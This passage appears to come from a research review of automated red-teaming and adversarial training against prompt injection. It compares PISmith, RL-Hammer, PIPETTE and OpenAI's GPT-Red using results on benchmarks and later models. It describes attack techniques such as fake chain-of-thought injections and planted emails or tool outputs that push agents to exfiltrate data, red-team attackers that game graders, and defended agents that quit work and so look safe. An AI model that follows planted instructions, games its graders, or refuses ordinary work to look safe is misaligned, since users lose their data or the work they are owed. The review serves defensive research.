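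### Training on one benchmark, testing on another

He and colleagues ran both red-teamers on 560 tasks from AgentDyn, a benchmark of multi-step agent work. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's goal. The targets were Qwen3-4B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 (Llama-8B below). The team kept every injection that succeeded at any point in 250 steps of attacker training, then retrained the target on those injections by imitation or by reinforcement learning.

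They tested the retrained models on AgentDojo instead, because a deployed agent will meet requests, tools and attacks that were not in its training. A model tested on its own training tasks could do well by remembering them. The test tasks are not fully separate from the training tasks, because AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. The two benchmarks share general tools for email, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar, such as transferring money, but no individual user task or attacker's task appears in both.

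The study tested each model on three attacks that were not used in training. One, ChatInject, is static. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are adaptive and could make up to 250 and 248 attempts per task, respectively. The study reports each model's worst-case ASR, which is the highest of the three attacks' success rates over 40 tasks.

On Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of the training tasks at least once and supplied 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and supplied 4,282. The two were closer on Llama-8B, where PISmith broke 27.32% and supplied 1,783 attacks, and RL-Hammer broke 25.18% and supplied 1,671. The table gives the worst-case ASR after retraining, with the number of hijacked tasks out of 40.

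| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% (11) | 47.5% (19) |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% (10) | 27.5% (11) |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 20.0% (8) |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% (6) | 12.5% (5) |

### Nineteen tasks against eleven

The comparison depends mostly on the first row. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, a news report on the study, points out that the rates of 47.5% and 27.5% represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks, and calls the test small and tough. If we treat the two results as independent samples, a rough 95% interval for the gap runs from −1 to 41 percentage points, so the results are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a very large one.

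In the other three comparisons, PISmith is behind by one task in the first and two tasks in the second, and ahead by one task in the third. If the two collections were equally good, PISmith would be behind in at least three of four comparisons about 31% of the time by chance. MixAT also found that repeated attacks on a single model can give quite different results.

Running one adaptive attack on all 420 AgentDojo attack cases could take over 100,000 agent runs per defence, so He and colleagues chose 40 tasks on which static attacks had already hijacked the undefended Qwen3-4B. They preferred tasks on which the agent had completed both the user's request and the attacker's. The rates therefore don't estimate the share of all tasks an attacker would break.

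The Llama-8B results are particularly hard to interpret. Against the undefended model, TAP succeeded on 7.5% of the 40 tasks and the genetic search on 17.5%. After reinforcement learning, the worst-case rates were 25.0% and 27.5%. Either reinforcement learning made Llama-8B easier to hijack, or the worst case was ChatInject, which succeeded against the undefended model in 30.5% of the 420 cases.

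PISmith's additional attacks appear to have brought no clear benefit. On Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, its collection was two-thirds larger and covered twice as many tasks, but even the favourable end of the interval gives it an advantage of only about one percentage point. It is much less certain that the larger collection did harm.

### One technique in thousands of wordings

He and colleagues attribute the result partly to *mode collapse*, in which a red-teamer settles on a few techniques and repeats them. Suppose an attacker finds that falsely reporting the user's task as finished works on most tasks. GRPO reinforces the false report wherever it succeeds. An unfamiliar technique will probably fail more often at first, which makes the attacker less likely to try it again, and when it does succeed, it earns no more reward than the familiar one. The collection of attacks can then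 grow by thousands of injections that differ in names, amounts and phrasing but exploit the same weakness.

Wen and colleagues had already seen this in RL-Hammer. The attacker often settled on a fixed opening and closing that worked with any malicious goal, so anyone could reuse them without running the attacker model. The team tried to force variety by rewarding low similarity between injections. One version of the reward used BLEU, which measures shared runs of words, and BLEU similarity fell from 0.56 to 0.02. Another compared embeddings, and embedding similarity fell from 0.65 to 0.36. Success rates stayed at 99% or above in both cases.

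When the researchers read the injections, they found little real variety. The first attacker had changed capital letters and wording, and the second had put irrelevant questions in front of the same core text. Despite this shared text, a language model judge rated the second attacker's output 0.01 for similarity, compared with 0.96 for the original attacker's. Different training runs did produce different techniques, so pooling attacks from several runs might be an easy way to add variety, though neither this study nor PIPETTE tested it.

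PISmith's entropy bonus has a similar weakness. It encourages unpredictable wording, but an attacker can vary its wording without changing its technique. The bonus also shrinks once attacks begin to succeed.

He and colleagues checked for collapse directly by using dictionary learning to measure how well the techniques in each growing collection explained ChatInject. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early. PISmith's stalled or drifted downwards after the first 50 steps, even as it kept adding attacks. The drift may be partly an artefact, because heavily repeated techniques can dominate how the dictionary is fitted.

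A pilot experiment in the team's earlier RETA paper gives more direct evidence that narrow attacks make poor training data. In that experiment, He and colleagues added RL-Hammer's attacks, which were concentrated on two templates, to a training set of static attacks and retrained Qwen3-4B by imitation. Compared with the undefended model, average ASR on unseen static attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, but ASR on one unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

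Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found the same collapse in jailbreaks. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, they trained an attacker and a defender in alternation with GRPO, and the attacker's output became steadily less varied. Two recent techniques for preventing entropy loss did not solve the problem. The researchers suggest that the collapse may limit the defender's resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

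*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the effect in three runs with a different defender. Tava measured the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same harmful request. After 24 attacker updates, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its starting value, while first-attempt success against the original defender had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the distance first rose, to 141% and 166% of its starting value, so a developer who checked only early in training would have missed the later fall. RL-Hammer showed that embedding distance is a poor reward, but it is more informative here because Tava's attacker was not rewarded for increasing it.

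Unlike either Microsoft experiment, *CHASE* (2026) swapped only the source of the training attacks, keeping the base model, training procedure and tests the same. It did this for jailbreaks. Training on attacks from PAIR protected the model well against PAIR but much less against families that work differently, and reduced attack success rates by 28.6% on average. Training on attacks from CHASE's own attacker reduced them by 43.2%. That attacker was also trained by reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a narrow collection of attacks.

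### A reward for techniques not yet found

PIPETTE changes what the red-teamer is rewarded for. Its attacker still earns a reward for each success, and keeps PISmith's entropy bonus, but it also earns

$$r_{\text{cov}}=\Phi_{\text{attack}}\,(1-\text{ES}),$$

where $\Phi_{\text{attack}}$ is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and ES is the explainability score of the injection. A success that known techniques explain completely earns nothing extra, and one they don't explain at all earns 1. Failed attacks earn nothing under this rule however strange they are, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense.

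He et al. rebuild the dictionary of known techniques every 25 steps. If it never changed, the attacker could find one new technique and repeat it for the rest of training. If it covered only recent attacks, the attacker could later return to old techniques and be rewarded for them again. Each new dictionary therefore keeps the earlier records and adds only successful attacks that scored below 0.5, which also stops near-copies from filling it up.

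The new red-teamer broke 70.54% of the training tasks on Qwen3-4B and supplied 8,299 attacks. On Llama-8B, it broke 41.07% and supplied 2,112. With the same two training methods, worst-case ASR on Qwen3-4B was 20.0% after reinforcement learning and 2.5% after imitation. On Llama-8B, it was 10.0% after reinforcement learning and 5.0% after imitation. Across all four settings, attackers hijacked 15 of 160 tasks, compared with 33 when the models were trained on RL-Hammer's data and 43 when they were trained on PISmith's.

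This is stronger evidence than the original comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith, because PIPETTE's data did best in every setting and some of the gaps are large. PIPETTE's collection was also the largest, which shows that size does no harm in itself. But PIPETTE changed more than the reward. Its red-teamer attacked 12 tasks per step and the others only four, so over 250 steps it could return to each of the 560 tasks about five times, compared with about twice for the others. It would probably have broken more tasks even without the new reward. He and colleagues acknowledge the differences in sampling and dataset size, and say they have not shown that narrow coverage is the only cause of the gap.

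Other developers seem to have reached a similar diagnosis. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that most earlier red-teamers for prompt injection optimised for success and did not directly reward variety, but that the one Google used for Gemini 4 rewards novel techniques. Google has not published its list of techniques or any figures on how many the red-teamer covered. OpenAI has instead trained its attacker against many defenders at once.

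### Credit for each token

PIPETTE's second stage retrains the agent. A short warm-up teaches it to check, before acting, whether the material it has just read contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. Reinforcement learning then rewards the agent for making both checks and for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's.

A single reward for a whole run carries little information. An agent that spots an injection but gives up on the user's task gets zero for the outcome, exactly as if it had obeyed the attacker, and nothing indicates which of its words led to the failure. So He and colleagues also score each token. During training they know exactly where the injection is, and they can ask how probable each token would have been if the model had been told about it. They use two extra prompts that quote the injection, $z^+$,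 which tells the agent to ignore it, and $z^-$, which tells the agent to follow it. The score of the $j$-th token is

$$r_{\text{tok}}(y_j)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^+,y_{<j})}{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid H',z^-,y_{<j})}.$$

Here $H'$ is the contaminated material the agent has read, $y_{<j}$ is what it has written so far, and $\pi_\theta$ is the agent's own probability. Suppose the user asks for a summary of an email that contains an order to forward the inbox. Tokens that begin a forwarding command are more probable under $z^-$, so their scores are negative, while tokens that summarise the email are more probable under $z^+$ and have positive scores. Using two matching prompts cancels most of the effect of adding a prompt.

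Training subtracts the average from these scores, caps them, and adds them with a small weight to the score for the whole run. No token's score can change by more than 0.2. When the agent is in use, it never sees $z^+$ or $z^-$, so it has to learn to behave as if it had been warned.

The team added the components one at a time on Qwen3-4B and tested them on ChatInject and on 97 ordinary tasks.

| Training on PIPETTE's attacks | ASR | User's task completed under attack | Benign utility |
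|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 31.9% | 61.9% |
| Reward for the outcome only | 3.6% | 45.5% | 59.8% |
| With the two checks | 2.4% | 56.9% | 60.8% |
| With the two checks and token scores | 1.4% | 58.1% | 65.0% |

Most of the protection against this static attack comes from the attack collection and the ordinary reward. The checks mainly help the agent finish its work under attack. The token scores account for the last rise in benign utility, from 59 completed tasks to 63, a small difference on a test of this size.

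### Static and adaptive results

Static attacks almost never worked on the finished system. Across five kinds of attack on AgentDojo, average ASR was 0.48% for Qwen3-4B and 0.43% for Llama-8B. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, it was 0.70% and 0.50%. These results are little evidence of whether PIPETTE is an advance, because Meta SecAlign also stayed below 1% on both benchmarks and did slightly better than PIPETTE against ChatInject.

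The defences differ more clearly under adaptive attacks. The next table gives the share of the 40 hard tasks on which each search eventually succeeded. The SecOPD defence trains an agent on contaminated data to act as the model would on clean data.

| Model | Defence | TAP | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | None | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| Llama-8B | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| Llama-8B | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
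| Qwen3.6-27B | None | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | OpenAI's built-in instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | The same, with PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

The fall from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B is a large improvement, but the genetic search still hijacked four of the 40 tasks. These adaptive results for the complete system don't include Qwen3-4B, the model on which PISmith's data had done so badly.

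The attackers were also fairly weak. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote the injections, and its instructions contained nothing specific to PIPETTE, so the injections weren't designed to exploit the two checks. With a stronger attacker model, Nasr and colleagues reached a 96% success rate against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign. The 12.5% here isn't directly comparable, because it comes from a smaller Meta SecAlign model and different tasks, but the gap is good reason to expect that a stronger attacker would raise PIPETTE's rates too.

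PIPETTE also runs only one round of attacks and retraining. Its red-teamer attacks only the original model, so it cannot find weaknesses that the retraining introduces. He et al. leave repeated rounds to future work and note that an attacker starting from scratch might succeed too rarely against the hardened agent to learn anything.

### Why stopping work looks safe

ASR measures only whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, so an agent that quits whenever its data looks suspicious will score very well. Quitting is also much easier to learn than working safely, because the agent needs to recognise only a rough sign of trouble, such as a command in an email. An agent that finishes the task has to separate the planted instruction from the facts around it and then complete every remaining step correctly.

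All 12 models retrained by imitation or ordinary reinforcement learning lost some benign utility.

| Model and training method | Before | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 61.9% | 54.6% | 60.8% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 61.9% | 49.5% | 53.6% | 58.8% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 40.2% | 29.9% | 25.8% | 35.1% |
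| Llama-8B, imitation | 40.2% | 15.5% | 16.5% | 29.9% |

Imitation gave a lower ASR than reinforcement learning on every collection of attacks, for both models, but it also reduced benign utility more each time. Utility fell most for Llama-8B trained by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, from 40.21% (39 of the 97 ordinary tasks) to 15.46% (15 tasks). This model's worst-case ASR of 15.0% is weak evidence of a good defence, because an attacker's task also takes several correct tool calls, and the model could rarely manage those for its own user.

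The same problem affects the main comparison. On Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning, the model trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack, but it completed 59 ordinary tasks, against 53 for the model trained on RL-Hammer's. Some of RL-Hammer's apparent advantage may come from its model completing fewer tasks of any kind, including injected ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because PIPETTE's data gave both a lower ASR and higher utility than RL-Hammer's in that setting.

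The full PIPETTE system avoided the loss. Its benign utility was slightly above the original model's on Qwen3-4B (64.95%) and Llama-8B (41.24%), and about one percentage point below the original's on the two larger models. SecOPD lowered Qwen3.6-27B's benign utility by nine points. A quarter of the tasks in PIPETTE's reinforcement learning contained no attack, so the agent could not do well by treating everything as suspicious. For the same reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues include harmless requests in the defender's training and reward helpful answers to them.

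Defences that leave the model unchanged also face this trade-off. The detector Prompt Guard cut ChatInject's success against Qwen3-4B from 46.2% to 0.2%. It also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 31.9% to 16.2%, because the material it discarded often contained what the user needed. Yin and colleagues tested seven defences of this general kind against PISmith, and none both resisted the attacks and preserved ordinary performance.

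Even the completion rate under attack can mislead, because an agent may complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. Under the genetic search, SecOPD completed the user's task in 92.5% of runs, and the attacker succeeded in 30.0%. These figures add to 122.5%, so the agent did both in at least nine of the 40 runs. A better measure would count only the runs in which the agent finished the user's task and ignored the attacker's, which is the outcome PIPETTE rewards in training.

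## Self-play at production scale: GPT-Red and GPT-5.6

PIPETTE's red-teamer attacked only the original agent. Self-play removes that limit by training attacker and defender together, so that progress by either makes the other's task harder. OpenAI used self-play to build GPT-Red, an attacker model that it announced in July 2026 and keeps for internal use. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, one of its production models.

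### One model on both sides

A year earlier, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an academic forerunner, Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both attacker and defender in a jailbreak game. As attacker, the model rewrites a plain request. It tries to make a harmful request stealthier without losing its purpose, or a harmless one look suspicious while keeping it harmless. As defender, the model answers the rewritten request without seeing the attacker's private reasoning. A judge model then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

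The defender gains points for giving a harmless answer, for refusing a harmful request and for answering a harmless request, and loses points for doing the opposite. The attacker's score is the negative of the defender's, so the game is zero-sum.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee for a simplified version of this game. Let $r(y_A,y_D)$ be the defender's score when it gives answer $y_D$ to prompt $y_A$, where 0 or more counts as safe. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If training reaches one, and $\pi_D^*$ is the defender's strategy there, then

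$$r\bigl(y_A,\ \pi_D^*(y_A)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for every prompt } y_A .$$

The proof assumes that a refusal scores 0. The defender could always refuse everything, so its score at equilibrium must be at least 0. If the attacker could lower that score by switching to another prompt, it would have a reason to change its strategy, and the two would not be at equilibrium. Therefore, no prompt can bring the defender's score below 0.

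This resembles the min-max guarantee for images, except that it covers every possible prompt instead of a bounded set of changes. It is also much harder to use, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a perfect equilibrium may be hard to reach in practice. In the theorem, "safe" means only that the scoring model rates the answer as safe, and a model that refuses everything also meets that standard.

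The experiments are more useful than the theorem. Self-play produced attacks that were 21.8% more varied, as measured with sentence embeddings, than those from an attacker trained against a fixed defender. The defender trained through self-play was 65.5% more robust on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks, than one trained against fixed attackers.

### What GPT-Red may change

Self-RedTeam trained on single exchanges of a question and an answer. OpenAI wanted an attacker that could handle the long, varied work of an agent. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain how the company got enough material. (Eric Wallace also led the 2024 paper on the instruction hierarchy.) The team took tasks that it already used to train its models' ordinary skills and marked a place in each where an attacker could write. For indirect injections, these places included:

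- the text of one website that the defender reads while browsing
- the body of an email or the description of a calendar entry
- the output of a tool supplied by an outside developer
- selected files in a coding project
- an image, such as a banner advertisement in a screenshot or a scanned receipt.

For direct injections, Wallace and colleagues expanded the tasks that Guo and colleagues had built for IH-Challenge. In these tasks, the attacker edits one message to make the model break a rule in a higher-ranked message. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks. They contrast this breadth with earlier automated red-teaming, which they describe as either prompting models to act as attackers or training attackers on narrow goals in few environments. They include Google's 2025 work on defending Gemini in this group.

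Under the threat model, GPT-Red may alter a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, but not, for example, the file where a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at the point of attack. It can query the defender a limited number of times and sometimes sees everything the defender did in response, often including the probabilities of the words the defender wrote.

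A stranger who plants an injection in someone's mailbox would rarely get that much feedback. But GPT-Red is also weaker than a real attacker in one way, because a real attacker could plant several pages that support one another.

An attacker trained to succeed will also try to cheat, such as by changing parts of the task that no outsider could control. Programs and language models therefore check each attack, for example its length or whether it fits the format of the tool's output, and an invalid attack receives no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks reject messages that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a superficial change such as translation, similar to the case that Rando and colleagues raised.

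The checks don't remove every dubious success. In one environment, the system message banned symbols outside ordinary text, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit such ambiguities, so some of what GPT-Red learned was how to exploit graders and badly worded rules.

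### One round of training

Suppose the defender is an assistant whose user wants it to find a document in the company's files. A round of training then runs as follows:

1. The training system selects this task, its files and one defender from a population of models.
2. It chooses one search result as the place of attack and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the assistant upload internal data to an outside address.
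3. GPT-Red drafts an attack and sends it to a testing tool. The tool puts the draft in the search result, runs the defender and returns what happened. GPT-Red revises the draft and tests it again, sometimes with code that tries many variants at once.
4. GPT-Red submits a final attack, and the system discards the trial runs.
5. The validity checks run, and GPT-Red gets a reward of 0 if the attack fails them.
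6. The system inserts the final attack, and the defender continues its work from that point.
7. GPT-Red earns a reward if the assistant uploads the data. The defender earns one by ignoring the injection and finding the document. Reinforcement learning then updates both models.

An assistant that abandons the search denies GPT-Red its reward but earns none itself. PIPETTE's reward protects against useless caution in the same way. Because both models can go unrewarded, the game is no longer zero-sum, so the theorem behind Self-RedTeam doesn't apply. Direct injections often have symmetrical rewards, because a program can check whether the defender broke the rule. For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. GPT-Red tries to raise that score, and the defender tries to lower it.

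The testing tool makes an attacker considerably stronger. The team gave an untrained attacker the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each reply. The attacker succeeded on more tasks with the sequence, and this advantage tended to grow with the number of queries.

### Many defenders

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. PISmith and RL-Hammer had shown the same narrowing. OpenAI addressed this by training the attacker against many defenders, especially models robust to different kinds of attack. No single attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to look for each one's weakness.

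To check this, the team trained an attacker against nine frozen models and replayed each successful attack on the other models. Many did not transfer, which shows that the attacker tailored its messages to particular models. This is weaker evidence that it used many techniques, since one technique may need different wording for each model. PIPETTE's developers scored their attacks against a dictionary of techniques, and a similar measurement would be useful here. For the finished GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues rely on reading its attacks, which they describe as strongly diverse even within a single environment.

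GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. It trained against defenders that included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. The run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 model, which made it the largest safety training run anyone had publicly described.

A smaller experiment compared self-play with training against fixed attackers. The team trained one defender on the IH-Challenge tasks against each of three attackers: a fixed model that wrote attacks without testing them, a fixed model with the testing tool, and a model that trained along with the defender. The defender in the self-play setup improved fastest and was the most robust on held-out tests. MixAT had shown that refreshing attacks helps small open models, and this result extends that finding to OpenAI's reasoning models. However, the held-out tests came mostly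 from attackers that OpenAI had trained, which may favour a defender trained against such an attacker.

The attacks also changed during training, starting with crude attempts to override the system message. Later the attacker discovered *fake chain-of-thought* attacks, in which the planted text imitates the private reasoning a model writes before answering. The model then treats the attacker's conclusions as its own. This family of attacks was new to OpenAI, although Ye and colleagues found it independently in 2026. Self-play can evidently find techniques that nobody put into it, unlike a fixed list of attacks.

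By the end, GPT-Red was a better attacker than most of the people OpenAI compared it with. OpenAI tested it on scenarios it had not trained on, taken from a late-2025 public competition on indirect prompt injection (Dziemian et al., 2026). OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that GPT-Red successfully attacked GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human contestants. GPT-Red also hijacked a live vending-machine agent in OpenAI's office. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not consider.

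### From GPT-Red to GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red against other models, then used it to write injections for GPT-5.6's training. These injections were part of a much larger mix of ordinary and safety tasks. The paper and the announcement leave open whether GPT-Red kept revising its attacks as GPT-5.6 changed. If it did not, GPT-5.6 trained on a fixed collection of attacks, though from a far stronger source than the programs that generated the attacks for StruQ and Meta SecAlign.

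OpenAI also alternates between attack and defence from one release to the next. Weaker predecessors of GPT-Red had supplied attacks for its models since GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.3 (the paper and the announcement differ on which). Each more robust model can then serve as a harder opponent for the next attacker, a cycle OpenAI calls a flywheel.

Wallace and colleagues created part of the test data by splitting a collection of attacks by strength. They ran each attack several times against a defender model and ranked the attacks by how often they succeeded. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half, and the stronger half became a test. Developers normally split attacks at random, which puts near-copies of the same message in both halves.

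The split withholds the most instructive attacks from the model that people will use, but it lets researchers test whether training on attacks that often fail also protects against attacks that often succeed. Because the split does not separate attack families, a clumsy fake chain of thought could fall in the training half and a convincing one in the test half. Success would then show resistance to a better version of a known technique.

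The team also held out one whole dataset from each area, such as web search, and excluded all agentic coding data from GPT-5.6's adversarial training. These held-out sets measure transfer to new tasks and, for coding, to a new setting.

### The results by degree of novelty

In published tests, GPT-5.6's results range from resisting nearly every attack to failing on almost half. The table lists what was new in each test, which helps explain the differences.

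| Test | Result | New to GPT-5.6 | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red in held-out environments | 0.05% of attempts succeeded | Wording and task | Written live |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | 95.9% resisted, up from 5.2% for GPT-5.1 | Wording | Stored |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Under 4% of attempts succeeded | Wording and task | Written live |
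| Held-out attacks, datasets and the coding domain | From just over 50% to 89% resisted | Strength, task or whole setting | Stored |
| Human attacks from the competition | All resisted | Wording, task and author | Stored |

The largest improvement was on fake chain-of-thought attacks, but this was probably the least novel test. OpenAI collected the test attacks from an attacker that specialised in this family, while GPT-Red was generating attacks of the same family for training. The baseline, GPT-5.1, had trained on the instruction hierarchy but not on attacks from a strong automated red-teamer. The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% therefore shows that a developer can nearly eliminate a known weakness once an attacker has found it and produced enough examples. Retraining helped Meta SecAlign much less against delayed injections.

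Defences usually do better against stored attacks than against adaptive ones. GPT-5.6 partly reverses this pattern, since it did much worse on the held-out collection than against a live GPT-Red. The way the attacks were selected probably explains most of the difference. The held-out attacks had already succeeded against earlier models, and one set contained only the stronger half, while the live figures average over all of GPT-Red's attempts, including its failures. The live tests also left out OpenAI's additional safeguards, which would stop some attacks in a real product. Some of the remaining failures are due to grading errors, because a few test cases have wrong labels or ambiguous rules that keep any model from a perfect score.

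The same effect makes the 0.05% hard to interpret by itself. GPT-5.6 failed on 4.1% of the stored fake chain-of-thought attacks, which are also direct injections, and that is about 80 times the rate for GPT-Red's live attempts. The 0.05% describes the average attempt by one attacker, and an attacker who sends many messages, or only the best ones, should expect to succeed more often.

Indirect injections remain harder to stop than direct ones. The same gap appears in the GPT-5.6 system card, where the failure rate was low for attacks through chat and higher for attacks through tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

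### When the same attacker supplies both training and test

GPT-Red wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training and then tested the trained model by attacking it. Any family of attacks that GPT-Red never discovers will be missing from both the training data and the test, so it won't lower the test score. Holding out tasks doesn't help, because although the competition's scenarios were new to GPT-Red, it still tended to use the same kinds of attack.

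A second problem is that the defender trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. In the tests, GPT-Red could revise a message after seeing GPT-5.6's responses, so the attack was adaptive in that sense, but its weights stayed fixed. A harder test, like the one Guo and colleagues ran on their finished defender, would continue GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as the opponent. The low rates in the table don't predict the result of that test.

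A model that withstands GPT-Red, a strong and flexible attacker, in unfamiliar scenarios has learned more than how to resist a fixed list of messages, so the results are not circular. But they only measure resistance to attacks that GPT-Red can find. Evidence about other attacks has to come from independent attackers.

Some of that evidence comes from the competition. Wallace and colleagues replayed the attacks that human contestants wrote, and GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The grader recorded one success, but a person later judged it to be a grading error. The contestants did not learn their methods from GPT-Red, so its blind spots should not affect this test. GPT-5.6 also did better on Tensor Trust, a public set of direct injections that players of an online game had written by 2024.

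But these replays are static. The contestants never saw GPT-5.6 and could not revise a message after it failed. Most of their attacks were weak to begin with, since they had beaten GPT-5.1 in only 13% of scenarios in OpenAI's comparison. A perfect score shows that training on a machine's attacks did not leave GPT-5.6 open to the tricks people used in 2025, but it is little evidence of how the same people would do if they could attack GPT-5.6 directly.

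### Usefulness and the gaps that OpenAI names

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6's general abilities, built tasks to detect needless refusals, and reports that ordinary capabilities were unaffected. It published no figures for the refusal tests, so outsiders can't judge how large a loss those tests would have detected. This matters because adversarial training often made the models in the smaller experiments somewhat less useful.

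GPT-5.6 should be less exposed to this problem because its adversarial tasks were ordinary tasks with an attack added, and the defender had to finish them to earn its reward. These tasks were also only part of a broad training mix. A useful test would compare the share of attacked tasks that GPT-5.6 completes correctly while ignoring the injection with the share it completes when no one attacks.

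GPT-Red had less training on images, multi-turn attacks and jailbreaks, which Wallace and colleagues name as areas to expand. The gap in multi-turn attacks matters for delayed injections, which take effect only in a later turn. Wallace and colleagues also write that "robustness remains far from solved", a more cautious assessment than readers might draw from the figures for direct injection.

### GPT-6 Astra and an outside test

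OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, came out in September 2026 and continued the GPT-Red approach. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra resisted indirect injections in 99.79% of queries, up from 96.23% for the comparison model, GPT-5.6 Sol. On direct injections, Astra reached 99.99%. Both results come from the automated GPT-Red tests that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5.6. A test that a model passes 99.99% of the time can barely measure further improvement, and OpenAI has already retired two older injection tests for that reason.

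The system card also includes results from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security weaknesses. Gray Swan used 1,810 attacks selected from those gathered in its indirect prompt injection arena in the first months of 2026. The attacks covered coding, computer use and other tools, with aims such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments. Gray Swan estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% of the time against Astra, averaged over the harmful behaviours tested.

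GPT-5.6 had resisted every human attack from late 2025, but by the first of those numbers it was considerably more vulnerable to a selection gathered only a few months later. Part of the difference comes from the test, which allowed 15 attempts and used attacks that Gray Swan had selected. Even so, these attacks were also stored messages, and no attacker was revising them against GPT-5.6.

The two tests also differ in how much improvement they show for Astra. Failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21% of queries on OpenAI's own indirect test, a factor of about 18, while the rate on Gray Swan's test fell by a factor of about three. The tests use different units, but converting Gray Swan's figures to a rate per attempt, on the rough assumption that attempts are independent, raises its factor only to about 3.5. Other protections may also have contributed to the Gray Swan result, because the version of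 Astra tested had its safeguards enabled.

We would expect a gap like this if training had improved resistance to GPT-Red's kinds of attack more than resistance in general. Other explanations are possible, since the tests use different tasks and the Gray Swan attacks may be harder to reduce further. Either way, the threefold improvement deserves more weight from an outside observer, because it was measured on attacks that OpenAI's red-teamer had not written. It is still a large gain for one generation of models.

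For jailbreaks, OpenAI separated training from testing more carefully. Half of the prompts in each of Astra's static jailbreak tests came from an attacker whose output was not used in training. Another test used attackers that adjust their strategy over several turns of conversation with the model. OpenAI describes these attackers as quite different from those used in training, and counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the allowed attempts. Astra did better than its predecessors on both kinds of test. These tests address two of the gaps in GPT-Red's training, and the same design would make the injection results more convincing.

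### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's models have also become harder to hijack. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 test scenarios. On a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, the attack success rate fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

That 2.0% can be safely compared with Astra's 8.5% only if both companies used the same attacks and scoring. The results also can't be credited to adversarial training alone, because The Decoder describes Opus 5 as nearly immune in Anthropic's own software, where other safeguards may contribute. If the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers would try, a result of zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%.

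Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September 2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model makes a slightly weaker claim, that it did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. But a model can resist injection without being cautious in general. Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions, and in tests of agents without production safeguards, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in Anthropic's comparison.

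## What a low attack success rate does and does not guarantee

GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 in 0.05% of attempts. That figure describes attacks that OpenAI ran, whereas people who rely on the model need to know how it will handle attacks that a stranger chooses later. An argument that the first doesn't settle the second goes as follows:

1. A test runs only a sample of the possible attacks.
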